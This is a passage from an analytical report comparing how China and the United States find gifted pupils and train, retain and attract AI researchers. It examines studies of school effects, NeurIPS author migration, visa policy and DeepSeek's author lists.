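Ellison and Swanson used 2007 AMC 12 results to study how much an American pupil's school matters. They counted pupils who scored at least 100 points, which is about as hard as scoring a perfect 800 on the SAT mathematics section. The AMC is more reliable than the SAT at this level. Only 15% of pupils who score 800 on the SAT section do so again if they retake it, and the group's average on the retake is 752. Ellison and Swanson excluded selective schools from most of their analysis, so the gaps they found there are between ordinary public schools.

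Local families explain some of the differences. Each extra percentage point of adults with graduate degrees went with about 7% more high scorers. But large gaps remained between schools with similar populations:

| Number of high scorers compared with what a school's population would predict | Share of schools |
|---|---|
| Less than half | 32% |
| More than twice | Over 11% |
| More than five times | 1% |

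The gaps were wider still at a score of 120, which is well above the 99.9th percentile nationally. A school one standard deviation above the average produced about 2.5 times as many such pupils as expected, compared with 1.85 times at the lower score.

Parents of gifted children may move near particular schools, and some schools encourage more pupils to enter. Ellison and Swanson tested these explanations, for example by looking at perfect SAT scores and at girls separately, and concluded that they could not account for most of the variation among schools. The differences also persisted between 2003 and 2007, so one group of friends encouraging each other was not the main cause. Several of the most surprising schools had a long-serving star teacher.

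Suppose, for a rough estimate, that all the schools are the same size and that the gaps are entirely due to what the schools do. Raising the weakest 32% of schools from half the average rate or less to the average would then add at least 16% more high scorers (32% × ½). The true gain could be smaller, because some of the variation still reflects the pupils. But the data cover only the 3,000 or so high schools that offered the contest, and other schools presumably have able pupils too.

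The pattern is more extreme for girls. In *The Gender Gap in Secondary School Mathematics at High Achievement Levels*, Ellison and Swanson found that the highest-scoring girls were concentrated in a very small set of elite schools. They infer that almost all girls with the ability to reach that level do not.

The exam-school studies found little benefit for pupils who just got in, which seems hard to reconcile with large school effects. Ellison and Swanson suggest that the AMC measures deeper problem-solving than state tests do, and that the strongest pupils may benefit more than those at the cut-off. If they are right, the United States could gain more from good mathematics coaches in ordinary schools than from additional selective schools. China's talent is also concentrated in a few schools, as the Hangzhou figures show, but this is partly deliberate, because those schools recruit the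 best pupils from a whole city.

### Counting pupils at the same stage

Comparing 100,000 Chinese trainees with six American team members sets an early stage in China against the last stage in the United States. Both countries send six pupils to the IMO, and the American team came second in 2026. The numbers are also similar one stage earlier. China's national training team in mathematics has about 60 members, and about 50 Americans attended the equivalent summer programme in 2007.

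A comparison using the 100,000 Chinese pupils has to allow for population, subject and age. They equal about 0.8% of the number who sat the 2026 gaokao, though some of those candidates were retaking it and many people of that age do not sit it. They are about 0.6% of a Chinese birth year, based on the roughly 16 million births a year when they were born. The same shares of an American birth year of 4 million would be 25,000 to 31,000 pupils.

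That total still covers five subjects. If a fifth of the pupils train in mathematics, the American equivalent is 5,000 to 6,000. The AIME had about 8,000 participants in 2007 from several school years, or about 2,700 per school year if they were spread evenly over three. Relative to population, China's competition classes in mathematics therefore probably select about twice as many pupils from each school year as the AIME does. The even split between subjects and the three school years are both guesses, so the true ratio could be well above or below two.

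The two groups receive very different amounts of training. An AIME participant in the United States may have only sat two exams and done some practice at home, while a pupil in a Chinese competition class trains for years. China's larger advantage, if it has one, is in the hours of training per pupil. Those hours may not produce better researchers, and the evidence supports only a wide range of estimates for programme effects.

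Neither the MAA's total of over 300,000 nor the Chinese AI contest's 170,000 entrants is a count of gifted pupils in one birth year. The MAA total includes entrants from more than 30 countries and covers contests for children as well as school-leavers, many of whom enter year after year. The Chinese figure covers only one of many competitions.

Another mistake is to compare gifted pupils using national average scores, which are weak evidence about the top 1 in 1,000. The averages can also be misreported. *China's average school day is 2 hours longer than the U.S* (Fore, 2025) reports that China scored about 552 in mathematics in the 2022 round of PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, against 465 for the United States. But 552 was the score of Macao, a city of about 700,000 people, and mainland China has no published result for that year.

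### How many STEM graduates China has

Claims about Chinese talent often shift from gifted teenagers to all science and technology graduates, a much larger group. Fortune (2025) cites 3.57 million Chinese STEM graduates in 2020, compared with 820,000 in the United States, and adds that Chinese state media now put the number above 5 million a year. Another common figure for China, 1.7 million, counts bachelor's degrees in science and engineering.

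These counts can all be right because they cover different qualifications. Chinese universities awarded just under 5 million bachelor's degrees in all subjects in 2023, so the 5 million STEM graduates cannot all have bachelor's degrees. The larger count must include many people from vocational colleges, whose courses usually last three years, as well as people with master's degrees and doctorates, all of whom the smaller count leaves out. Definitions of STEM also vary, and the 5 million figure is more recent than the 3.57 million one.

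If the 1.7 million and 3.57 million figures describe roughly the same period, the difference in qualifications and subjects accounts for a factor of 2.1 (3.57 ÷ 1.7) in the threefold gap. Growth since 2020, or a looser definition by state media, accounts for the remaining factor of 1.4 (5 ÷ 3.57).

The choice of figure changes the comparison with the United States:

| Chinese figure | Divided by 820,000 American graduates | Problem |
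|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6.1 | Later year, and possibly a broader definition |
| 3.57 million | 4.4 | None obvious: same year and same source |
| 1.7 million | 2.1 | Bachelor's degrees only, against all American STEM graduates |

The middle row is the one to use. China has a little over four times as many people as the United States, so the two countries produced about the same number of STEM graduates per person in 2020. China's total is still much larger, which matters to an industry that needs hundreds of thousands of engineers, but the total is weak evidence of how many people can do frontier AI research.

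### The two systems side by side

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| First selection | Coding teams and Yau classes at about 12, often after contest training in primary school | Talent searches from grade 4; AMC 8 up to grade 8 |
| Long-term training | Competition classes in five subjects, about 100,000 pupils a year | No national equivalent; selective schools, clubs and private courses |
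| Last stage before the IMO team | About 60 in the national training team | About 50 at summer training in 2007 |
| Main reward | Guaranteed university place for about 260 pupils a year | Prestige and a stronger university application |
| Pupils who miss out | Must catch up for the gaokao | Mostly continue in ordinary schooling |
| Who pays | Schools, families and state universities | Families, host schools, states and cities, sponsors; very little federal money |
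| Early university entry | USTC School of the Gifted Young | Local schemes such as UW Academy, with up to 40 pupils a year |
| Specialised university stage | Yao Class, Strong Base Plan, Yau's eight-year course | Ordinary admission and choice of subject |
| Cut or narrowed | Yau class admissions in Beijing; contest routes into the Strong Base Plan | Duke's talent search; CTY's free programme in Baltimore |
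| New or growing | AI contests for schoolchildren; university places in AI | Baylor's talent search; official sites for the national olympiads |

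## Counting who stays, who leaves and who arrives

A country can train a gifted student and then lose them to a foreign employer. Kaiming He won a first prize in China's national physics olympiad, which guaranteed him a place at Tsinghua University. After earning a doctorate in Hong Kong, he joined Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing and co-wrote the paper on deep residual networks, whose central idea is used in almost every generative AI model. MIT and Google DeepMind now employ him, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Washington Post article.

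An analyst can describe any country's pool of researchers with one equation:

researchers working there = (researchers originating there × retention rate) + arrivals from elsewhere

A country's talent programme directly raises only the number of talented people who originate there. The share who stay and the number who arrive from abroad depend on jobs, pay and visas.

### The Carnegie count

The fullest data on who stays, who leaves and who arrives come from Ma and Yang (2026), in Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* They studied people with papers at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors. They traced 10,280 of those authors, about 40%, from first degree to current employer. The career histories come from OpenReview, the website that handles the conference's submissions, where researchers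 enter their own details (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). AI tools processed the data and people checked the results.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 46% | 57% |
| First degree in the United States | – | 13% |
| Work in China | 27.1% | 40.6% |
| Work in the United States | 46.4% | 34.2% |
| China's retention rate | 57% | 69% |
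| United States' retention rate | – | 89% |
| Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for each American-origin researcher in China | 46 | 30 |

The decimals come from The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. China's retention rate is now above Europe's 60% but still below South Korea's 77%. Peking University has replaced Google as the top-ranked institution.

Ma and Yang also report a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States and a net loss of 1,729 for China. Each figure is the difference between the number who work in a country and the number who originated there, however long ago they moved, rather than migration in a single year. This follows from the American numbers. The United States employs about 3,520 of the 10,280 researchers (34.2%). Subtracting 2,145 leaves about 1,370, or 13% of the total, which matches the share who took their first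 degree there.

With that settled, the percentages give approximate head counts for the whole sample:

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Originated there | 5,900 | 1,370 |
| Stayed | 4,070 | 1,220 |
| Left | 1,830 | 150 |
| Arrived from elsewhere | 100 | 2,300 |
| Work there now | 4,170 | 3,520 |

### Two-thirds of the American pool came from abroad

The published percentages give the same answer. If 13% of the researchers originated in the United States and 89% of those stayed, then 11.6% of all the researchers both originated and work there. Since 34.2% of all the researchers work in the United States, about a third of that group is home-grown. The other two-thirds took their first degree in another country.

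American school programmes therefore affect the smaller part of the research pool. If they raised the number of American-origin researchers by 10%, the country would have about 3.5% more researchers, whereas a 10% fall in arrivals would leave it with about 6.5% fewer.

Almost all the researchers who work in China are home-grown. The estimate of 100 arrivals is a small difference between two large rounded numbers, so the real figure could be between about 70 and 130. Even 130 would be 3% of the total.

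The ratio of 30 to 1 between the two countries is partly due to China producing over four times as many of these researchers as the United States. Allowing for that, a Chinese-origin researcher is about seven times as likely to work in the United States as an American-origin researcher is to work in China (30 ÷ 4.3). The fall from 46 to 30 may not reflect a real change, because the 2022 study used a much smaller sample. At a ratio of about 46 to 1, a sample with 100 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States would contain only two American-origin researchers in China, and one more or one fewer would change the ratio greatly.

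### Why China's share rose

China could have gained researchers because more people started there or because more of them stayed. Multiplying origin by retention gives the home-grown share in each year:

- 2022: 46% × 57% = 26.2%
- 2025: 57% × 69% = 39.3%

The increase is 13.1 points, nearly all of the 13.5-point rise in the share working in China. To divide it, an analyst can multiply the change in each factor by the average of the other:

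- more people originating in China: 11 points × 63% = 6.9 points
- more of them staying: 12 points × 51.5% = 6.2 points

Higher retention and growth in the number of Chinese graduates each account for about half of the rise in China's home-grown share. If the retention rate had stayed at 57%, that share would have been only 32.5% in 2025, and the United States would probably still be ahead.

Only the first half can be due in large part to education, and competition classes account for a small part of it. It also reflects the expansion of university places in AI and a growing industry that attracted students who never entered a contest.

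Ma and Yang suggest two causes for the second half: graduates can more easily find AI jobs in China, and American visa rules have become stricter for Chinese graduate students in science. Pay in China has probably helped too. Ma described it as "pretty comparable" to Silicon Valley's, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). Chinese AI and chip companies have also been giving engineers shares to keep them.

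The same article opens by claiming that Silicon Valley's pull on China's best AI researchers is "fading fast". The figures only partly support this. Chinese-origin researchers working outside China made up 19.8% of the sample in 2022 and 17.7% in 2025, a small drop, while their share of the American pool rose by four percentage points. Even if all those abroad in 2022 were in the United States, they can account for at most about 4 of the 12 percentage points that the American share lost.

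Dilution probably explains much of the remainder. Shares add up to 100%, so rapid growth in China lowers everyone else's share even if nobody leaves. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, give figures for NeurIPS 2019 that allow a rough check. The conference accepted 1,428 papers, and 59% of a sample of authors worked for American institutions, against 11% for Chinese ones. Scaled up to the whole conference, that is at most 3,300 people at American institutions and about 600 at Chinese ones. Applying the 2025 shares to all 25,677 authors that year gives about 8,800 at American institutions and 10,400 at Chinese ones. The number at American institutions therefore more than doubled, even though their share fell by 25 percentage points.

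### How far one conference can be trusted

The 25,677 NeurIPS authors are too large a group to be the "Navy Seals" of the field, as Ma and Yang call them. Many are students, and most will never train a frontier model. Counting them also leaves out people at private laboratories who no longer publish.

China's lead over the United States in AI researchers is smaller when the measure is more selective. The data company Digital Science counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, a ratio of 3.6. At NeurIPS, the ratio is 1.2. Among the few thousand people who build the best models, it could well be below 1, but conference data can't confirm this.

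Ma and Yang also changed their sample, from a small random one for 2022 to everyone whose full career they could trace for 2025. If people with complete profiles differ from the rest, some of the apparent change since 2022 is due to the method. China leads by 6.4 points among the 40% they traced. The two countries would be level overall if the United States led by about 4.3 points among the other 60% (6.4 × 0.4 ÷ 0.6).

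A separate count by The Economist found that 51% of NeurIPS authors in 2025 had started in China, up from 29% in 2019. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* puts the share of Chinese graduates who stayed at nearly 70%. These figures imply a home-grown share of about 36% for China, compared with 39% in the other count. Both counts show a steep rise, but China's lead over the United States in 2025 may be only one or two percentage points.

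For a study of school programmes, the most awkward problem is how to define origin. Ma and Yang use the country of the first degree, presumably because online profiles rarely mention schools. This can hide migration before university, as in the case of the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who was born in Kazan, Russia, in 1988 and moved to Israel and then Canada as a child. He won two IMO gold medals for Canada, the second with a perfect score, then took a first degree in Toronto and a doctorate at Princeton. In July 2026 he received a Fields Medal as a professor in Toronto, and announced the same day that he would join OpenAI to work on AI safety, according to 量子位's *新晋菲尔兹奖得主，当天宣布加入OpenAI* (2026).

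Carnegie's definition makes Tsimerman Canadian, which is reasonable because Canada trained him for the olympiad. But he would have been counted as retained by Canada in 2025, and as a Canadian loss and an American gain a year later.

Defining origin by first degree works less well for pupils who go abroad at 18. Some of Qian's schoolmates from Hangzhou went straight to Oxford or Cambridge, and a Carnegie count would treat any who became AI researchers as British. Suppose that 10% of Chinese-schooled researchers took their first degree abroad and only 30% of those came back. The retention rate for everyone who went to school in China would then be 65% (0.9 × 69% + 0.1 × 30%), not 69%. For olympiad medallists the gap could be much larger. The same rule counts a teenager from Wuhan who goes to MIT at 18 as American, so the home-grown third of the American pool includes some people who went to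 school in other countries.

### Why most Chinese researchers in America stayed there

Sheehan and Zhuang followed the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who had Chinese first degrees and studied or worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. American institutions thus lost a little over 2% of the group a year, despite the pandemic, visa delays and prosecutions of Chinese scientists, many of which collapsed.

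Of the 87, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors. The remaining six were still finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts.

This result and the finding that China now keeps 69% of its researchers can both be true, because they cover different groups. Sheehan and Zhuang counted how many people already in the United States stayed there. Ma and Yang looked at where everyone with a Chinese first degree now works, including many people too young to have been in the 2019 sample.

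An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose that 1,000 of the 5,900 Chinese-origin researchers in the 2025 sample were in the United States in 2019 and that 100 of them returned to China, while 81% of the other 4,900 work in China. China then has 4,070 of the 5,900 researchers (100 + 3,970), or 69%, even though 90% of the older group did not return. Sheehan and Zhuang give the same explanation, that researchers already in the United States tend to stay but fewer of the new generation seem to be coming.

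The definitions also differ. Sheehan and Zhuang classify people by where their employer is headquartered, so a researcher at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory counts as working for an American institution.

A simple head count understates the importance of the ten who left for China. Two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, studied at Tsinghua and Carnegie Mellon before starting Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models are among the best that anyone can download. In a count that gives each person equal weight, his departure is a loss of one researcher for the United States. Many American start-ups now use Kimi, so the United States has regained some of the benefit.

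Ideas also move between the United States and China through joint research. Since 2018, researchers in the two countries have written papers together more often than those in any other pair of countries, according to Metz and Tan's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*.

### Medallists and money

Olympiad contestants are the closest available group to alumni of a talent programme. *Why U.S. immigration matters for the global advancement of science* (Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues, 2023) found that about two-thirds of IMO contestants from developing countries wanted to take their first degree in the United States, but only a quarter did.

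The main obstacle was money. The working paper behind the article, *Why U.S. Immigration Barriers Matter for the Global Advancement of Science* (2021), describes a survey of 610 recent contestants from 76 countries. Among those from developing countries, 57% cited tuition or living costs as a very important reason for not applying to American universities. Only 11–15% of respondents said the same of the immigration climate. Respondents also chose between pairs of imaginary university places, such as Stanford without funding or Carnegie Mellon with it. Contestants from developing countries were 27 percentage points more likely than the others to choose the funded place.

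The survey took place in 2019, before the latest visa restrictions, and respondents may not be typical of the 5,666 people who had competed over the previous decade. It also covered a choice made at 18, years before they would need a visa for a first job. Even so, it suggests that a university that offers scholarships can benefit from training that another country paid for.

Many International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) medallists have already moved to the United States. Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues traced medallists from 1981 to 2000 and found that five times as many lived in the United States as had won medals for the American team. They then compared medallists who had the same IMO score, allowing for country and year. Those who moved to the United States had about five times as many mathematical publications, weighted by citations, as those who stayed at home (e^1.653 = 5.2).

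In the 2021 tables, migrants to the United States have a sixfold advantage over people who stayed at home in invitations to speak at the International Congress of Mathematicians. On weighted publications, they were ahead of migrants to countries other than Britain by a factor of only about 1.6. The summary of the 2023 article, however, describes migrants to the United States as up to six times as productive as migrants to other countries.

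Even the fivefold gap probably overstates the effect of moving. The researchers assumed that the 45% of medallists they could not trace had stayed at home, which probably adds many people who published little to the group who stayed. The most determined medallists may also be the ones who emigrate.

The 2023 article estimates that removing the barriers could raise the scientific output of future medallists by up to 50%, if the whole gap is due to moving. That is a gain for the world as a whole, and the country that trained the medallists may get none of it.

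### Visa, fee and travel rules

Both governments have recently made it harder for researchers to move. A 2020 US presidential order still keeps out some Chinese graduate students and researchers, mainly those from universities linked to China's policy of sharing civilian technology with the military. Ma called for its repeal in the Washington Post article.

The rules for skilled foreign workers keep changing. American companies hire most of these workers on H-1B visas, and in 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new visas. About 70 employers paid it, for 85 applications in total, according to Reuters' *US proposes upping H-1B visa fee to more than $100,000* (2026). In June 2026 a federal judge struck down the fee in a case brought by 20 states (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*), and in July an appeals court refused to suspend that ruling (Raymond,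 *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). Trump still extended the measure in September for another year. A judge in California has since thrown out the policies that implemented it (Law360, *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*).

The administration is also trying to bring the fee back by regulation. The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposes a charge of $103,265 on every petition that counts towards the annual limit of 85,000 visas, and the rule could become final by the end of 2026. An H-1B visa lasts three to six years, so the charge comes to between $17,000 and $34,000 a year. That would matter little to a leading laboratory hiring a researcher it badly wanted, but it might matter to a start-up. Universities are exempt from the annual limit, so the cost would fall mainly on companies, including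 those hiring foreign students straight from American doctorates.

Metz and Tan report that many Chinese researchers, even those with a visa, avoid leaving the United States in case officials do not let them back in.

Since 15 September 2026, China has been able to stop people from leaving if it suspects them of breaking export-control or technology-trade rules in ways that threaten industrial or technological security. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) adds that the authorities had reportedly already kept some senior AI engineers from travelling abroad. Such bans may raise China's retention rate for a while. They also give a Chinese researcher in California a reason not to go home, since they might not be able to leave again.

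China has had little success in attracting foreign researchers, although it wants them. Over the past two years it has introduced a visa for scientists and offered generous research grants, according to The New York Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). The roughly 100 arrivals in the Carnegie sample include people who came long before these schemes, and the sample would not include researchers recruited in 2026. But the American figure is 2,300, so China would need many years of rapid growth to catch up. For now, its capacity depends on the people it educates and keeps.

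### Putting retention into the estimate

In a contest between two countries, a researcher who moves to the rival counts twice, once as a loss at home and once as a gain for the other side. Suppose a Chinese programme adds 100 researchers who behave like the average Chinese-origin researcher of their time:

| Year | Work in China | Work in the United States | Change in China's position relative to the United States |
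|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 37 | 56 | −19 |
| 2022 | 57 | At most 43 | At least +14 |
| 2025 | 69 | At most 31 | At least +38 |

The 2019 row comes from Sheehan and Zhuang's figures, which include students and count people by where their employer is headquartered, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. But the change of sign is too large for these differences in definition to explain. A successful Chinese talent programme would probably have helped American AI more than Chinese AI in 2019, but it would now help Chinese AI more.

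With a retention rate of 50%, the invented country gained between one and four fully equipped researchers. China's rate of 69% would raise that to between about 1.4 and 5.5.

That rate describes all Chinese-origin authors, and the strongest alumni probably leave more often. Among the IMO contestants from developing countries in the 2019 survey, only 51% took their first degree in their home country. A sensible range for the retention rate of alumni of China's competition classes is therefore 50% to 70%. At the bottom of that range, if everyone who left went to the United States, the programme would do nothing for China's relative position, however many researchers it produced. No published study reports this rate, so the range must stay wide until someone traces the alumni by school.

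## Tracing AI laboratory staff back to their schooling

Following gifted pupils into their careers takes decades, and nobody seems to have done it for China's competition classes. A quicker method is to start with the people who already build frontier models and find out where they went to school. This measures coverage (the share of these people who attended the classes) but not precision (the share of the classes' pupils who went on to build frontier models). To learn anything about the classes' effect, the analyst also needs data on similar people who did not get these jobs.

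### How to trace a laboratory's staff

Researchers usually start with the list of authors on a model's technical papers. Laboratories also credit staff who aren't researchers, so the list needs sorting. One example is DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model rivalled OpenAI's best in January 2025. Of the 197 authors on the report for its earlier V3 model, 30 labelled data and 17 worked in business and compliance (Zegart and Johnston, 2025, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*). Only the remaining group of about 150, who worked in research and engineering, belongs in a count of frontier researchers.

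The analyst then reconstructs each career from theses, personal websites and supervisors' pages. For example, *My former PhD student Junxiao Song pushing the limits with DeepSeek* (Palomar, 2025) credits Song with the training method that DeepSeek used for R1. This work is slow, but the analyst rarely confuses two people with the same name.

The third step is to look for signs of early selection, mainly in published lists of olympiad teams, national prize winners and pupils who qualified for guaranteed university places. Only contests for schoolchildren count. For example, Peking University lists Zhewen Hao, who now works on training data at DeepSeek, as a former captain of its student supercomputing team, but this is not evidence that Hao was selected at school. The lists omit pupils who spent years in a competition class but won nothing, so they give only a minimum count of staff who were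 selected early.

Finally, the analyst compares the staff with a reference group, such as people who studied the same subject at the same universities in the same years. Most published claims about laboratories lack this comparison.

### What DeepSeek's author lists show

Zegart and Johnston carried out the first two steps for five DeepSeek papers. They used OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research publications, to find every institution at which each author had published. In June 2026 they extended the study to seven papers in *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, published by the Hoover Institution:

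| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Chinese affiliations only | 111 (55%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Any American affiliation | 49 | 80 |
| Average citations of those with an American affiliation | About 2,200 | 4,108 |
| Median citations of all authors | 249 | 681 |

The share is uncertain because 85 authors had no known affiliation in 2026. If all of them had worked abroad, only 41% of DeepSeek's authors would have purely Chinese careers, and if none had, 65% would. The higher figure is probably closer, because the authors without known affiliations in the 2025 study had published very little, so they were probably young and had less time to go abroad.

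OpenAlex takes affiliations from research papers, so "never left China" means only that none of a person's papers lists an affiliation outside China. Someone who took a first degree in London but published nothing there would count as never having left.

More seriously, OpenAlex can merge several people who share a name, which happens easily when Chinese names are written in Latin letters. Zegart and Johnston's list of American affiliations includes Pfizer, Amgen and Boston Children's Hospital, which are unlikely employers for people who build language models. They describe DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as having moved repeatedly between China and the United States, but Xinmin Weekly (2025) reports that he never studied abroad. They also list Zhenda Xie as having spent eight years at the University of California, Los Angeles, and as affiliated with Optica, a society for optics researchers.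 A blogger who looked up DeepSeek's researchers individually found that Xie had taken both degrees in China (College Towns, *Where Did the DeepSeek Team Go to University?*).

Merged profiles could distort the study's best-known finding, that researchers with American ties are the most cited. Combining two people's papers in one profile adds both foreign addresses and citations, so these errors alone could produce the pattern. Some of the 80 are probably leading researchers who trained in the United States, but the average of 4,108 citations is weak evidence of how much that training contributed.

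The figures for the most committed authors raise the same doubt. In 2025 Zegart and Johnston identified a "Key Team" of 31 people who had contributed to all five papers. They had affiliations for 28 of them, of whom 14 had worked only in China. The 2026 update counts 31 people on all seven papers, who must be nearly the same group, but now just ten have worked only in China. The drop is more likely to come from changes in the database than from several people taking foreign posts within 14 months while still writing papers for DeepSeek.

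Tracing by hand finds a higher share of people educated in China. The College Towns blogger found degrees for 12 of the 18 core contributors to DeepSeek's R1. All 12 had studied in China, if Song's doctorate from Hong Kong counts as Chinese. The Economist likewise reports that none of the 18 held a degree from outside China. DeepSeek therefore shows that a country can now train people for frontier research without sending them abroad, but it provides much less evidence about which schools they came from.

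Zegart and Johnston also use citations to argue that DeepSeek's researchers were less "green" than the press had suggested. The Key Team's median citation count was 501, compared with 338 for the 265 people on OpenAI's author list for its o1 model. But this compares DeepSeek's most committed researchers with everyone on OpenAI's list. The median for DeepSeek's full list was 249, lower than OpenAI's. The rise to 681 a year later partly reflects other researchers citing DeepSeek's own papers, so it doesn't show that the company had hired more experienced people.

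### Where the claim about competition classes comes from

Wu writes in the Financial Times that DeepSeek's team of more than 100 came almost entirely from competition classes. Wu bases this on an interview with Wang Zihan, who interned there in 2024, and gives no count or list of names. Wang's account is an anecdote, though it deserves some weight because young colleagues often know where the others went to school.

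The Hoover studies cannot confirm or refute it, because pupils do not normally publish research. OpenAlex records would look the same whether an author who had spent their whole career in China had attended a famous competition class in Wuhan or an ordinary small-town school.

Wu adds that almost everyone on the team had won a medal in a big international science competition. This is much harder to believe, because China sent only 23 contestants to the international olympiads in 2025, or about 230 over ten years at that rate. A team with 90 such medallists would include nearly two-fifths of them. Yet only five of the 43 Chinese contestants in the informal Zhihu count worked at technology companies of any kind. Wang's colleagues may well have won medals, but probably mostly in national or university contests.

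The core contributors' first degrees also suggest that the team was not made up of international medallists. International gold medallists can usually choose their university, as Lou Tiancheng could when he joined Tsinghua's Yao Class. The College Towns blogger identified nine of the contributors' first degrees, and only one was from Peking University and none from Tsinghua, though some of the nine went on to one of the two as postgraduates. Haowei Zhang started at the little-known Heilongjiang Institute of Engineering. The nine could still have attended competition classes, since most pupils in those classes never win a guaranteed university place.

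### Why the share of alumni means little without a base rate

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of a laboratory's staff attended competition classes. About 0.6% of each Chinese birth year attends these classes, so former pupils are over-represented by a factor of about 130 compared with their birth year as a whole. But the laboratory hires from a few leading universities. If 70% of the computer science students there also attended competition classes, then hiring from those students at random would produce a staff with about 70% former pupils.

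If those universities have 10,000 such students and the laboratory hires 100, the figures are:

- former pupils: 80 hired out of 7,000, or 1.14%
- other students: 20 hired out of 3,000, or 0.67%

Former pupils are 1.7 times as likely to get a job there. Knowing that a student attended such a class raises the estimated chance of being hired only from 1% to 1.14%, so the classes explain little of who gets hired. The ratio for any base rate is

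ratio of hiring chances = (staff who attended ÷ staff who did not) ÷ (students who attended ÷ students who did not)

The same 80% can mean very different things:

| Share of students at the universities who attended a class | Former pupils' chance of being hired, compared with other students |
|---|---|
| 20% | 16 times as high |
| 50% | 4 times as high |
| 70% | 1.7 times as high |
| 80% | The same |
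| 89% | Half as high |

The last row corresponds to a real group. According to a school report that Wu cites, 24 of the 27 students (89%) in the Yao Class's 2019 intake had gold medals, presumably mostly from national contests. A laboratory that hired only from that class would consist largely of medallists even if its recruiters ignored medals.

Nobody seems to have published what share of students at the universities where DeepSeek recruits attended competition classes. This base rate could be high, because the classes take far more pupils a year than the most famous universities admit.

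To find out whether the classes affect hiring, a researcher could ask DeepSeek's technical staff, about 150 people, which secondary schools and classes they attended, and ask the same questions of 500 people who graduated from the same departments in the same years. Groups of that size would probably be enough to distinguish 80% attendance in one group from 70% in the other. If DeepSeek refused to take part, the researcher could check both groups against the public lists of contest winners, but this would miss pupils in both groups who hadn't won a contest.

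That comparison would still miss any help the classes give pupils in getting into good universities, because it only compares students within those universities. Measuring that benefit would take a cut-off study of admission to competition classes. A job at one laboratory is too rare an outcome for such a study. Even if all 356 DeepSeek authors had attended these classes, they would be only about one in 2,800 of the pupils selected over ten years. A doctorate in AI or a paper at a leading conference would be a more practical outcome to measure.

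Until someone collects such data, the estimate has to rely on the range for the programme effect. Suppose 90% of the V3 report's 150 technical authors, or 135 people, had attended competition classes. If 10–25% of their success were attributed to the programme, the classes would have added 14 to 34 researchers to the team, and at most about 68. Without the classes, DeepSeek would presumably have filled some of those posts with other able graduates, so its loss would have been smaller.

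### Olympiad alumni at American laboratories

Stories about American laboratories tend to feature founders and research leaders who did well in school contests. Examples include the three OpenAI founders who took part in olympiads and Alex Wei, who led the OpenAI project whose model reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 IMO problems and who has an IOI gold medal, according to xquant. These are anecdotes, and a fair count would list every founder and research leader at several laboratories before checking their school records.

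It would also need a fixed rule for who counts as selected. 听雨 notes that Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, reached the American training squad for the physics olympiad but did not make the final team. An analyst who counts Amodei as an olympiad success must also count everyone else who reached such a squad, including those with ordinary careers.

Deedy Das, who made the most systematic count, also found six medallists at Isomorphic Labs, Google's AI drug-discovery company. Dividing OpenAI's 38 medallists by the 483 people whom The Economist counted as contributors to GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, gives an upper limit of 8% for medallists' share of the company's staff. The actual share is lower, because OpenAI employs many more than 483 people.

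Of the roughly 9,000 medallists Das traced, 12% took their first degree at MIT, or about 43 a year over 25 years. MIT admits just over 1,000 undergraduates a year, according to 听雨, which gives a rough base rate of 4% traced medallists among its undergraduates. The highest plausible share at OpenAI is only about twice that. Mathematics and computer science students would be a closer comparison than undergraduates in all subjects, and a larger share of them presumably have medals.

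Both percentages leave out the medallists whom Das could not trace, so the ratio should be roughly right unless people at famous companies are easier to trace than MIT graduates in general. MIT is also just one of the places where OpenAI recruits, and a better base rate would cover all ten of OpenAI's main source universities. *OpenAI talent pipelines flow from universities* (Sánchez Baquedano, 2025) reports that all ten are American, led by Stanford and the University of California.

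Another possible error comes from AI companies that hire medallists as tutors for their models. xquant describes job advertisements offering IMO medallists up to $65 an hour to write or grade proofs. Someone who does this for a few weeks may list the company in an online profile, and an automated search could then count them as a researcher.

### Chinese degrees and the leaked Meta list

A different measure is the share of AI staff at American institutions who studied in China. The Economist found that 15% of the 483 GPT-5 contributors, about 72 people, had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. Among authors at American institutions who presented at NeurIPS in 2025, about 35% had a first degree from China.

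The GPT-5 list includes marketing, design and leadership staff, which explains part of this gap. If only half of the 483 people listed were researchers, and all 72 people with Chinese degrees were among them, 30% of the researchers would have Chinese degrees. OpenAI may also recruit differently from universities, which supply many NeurIPS authors.

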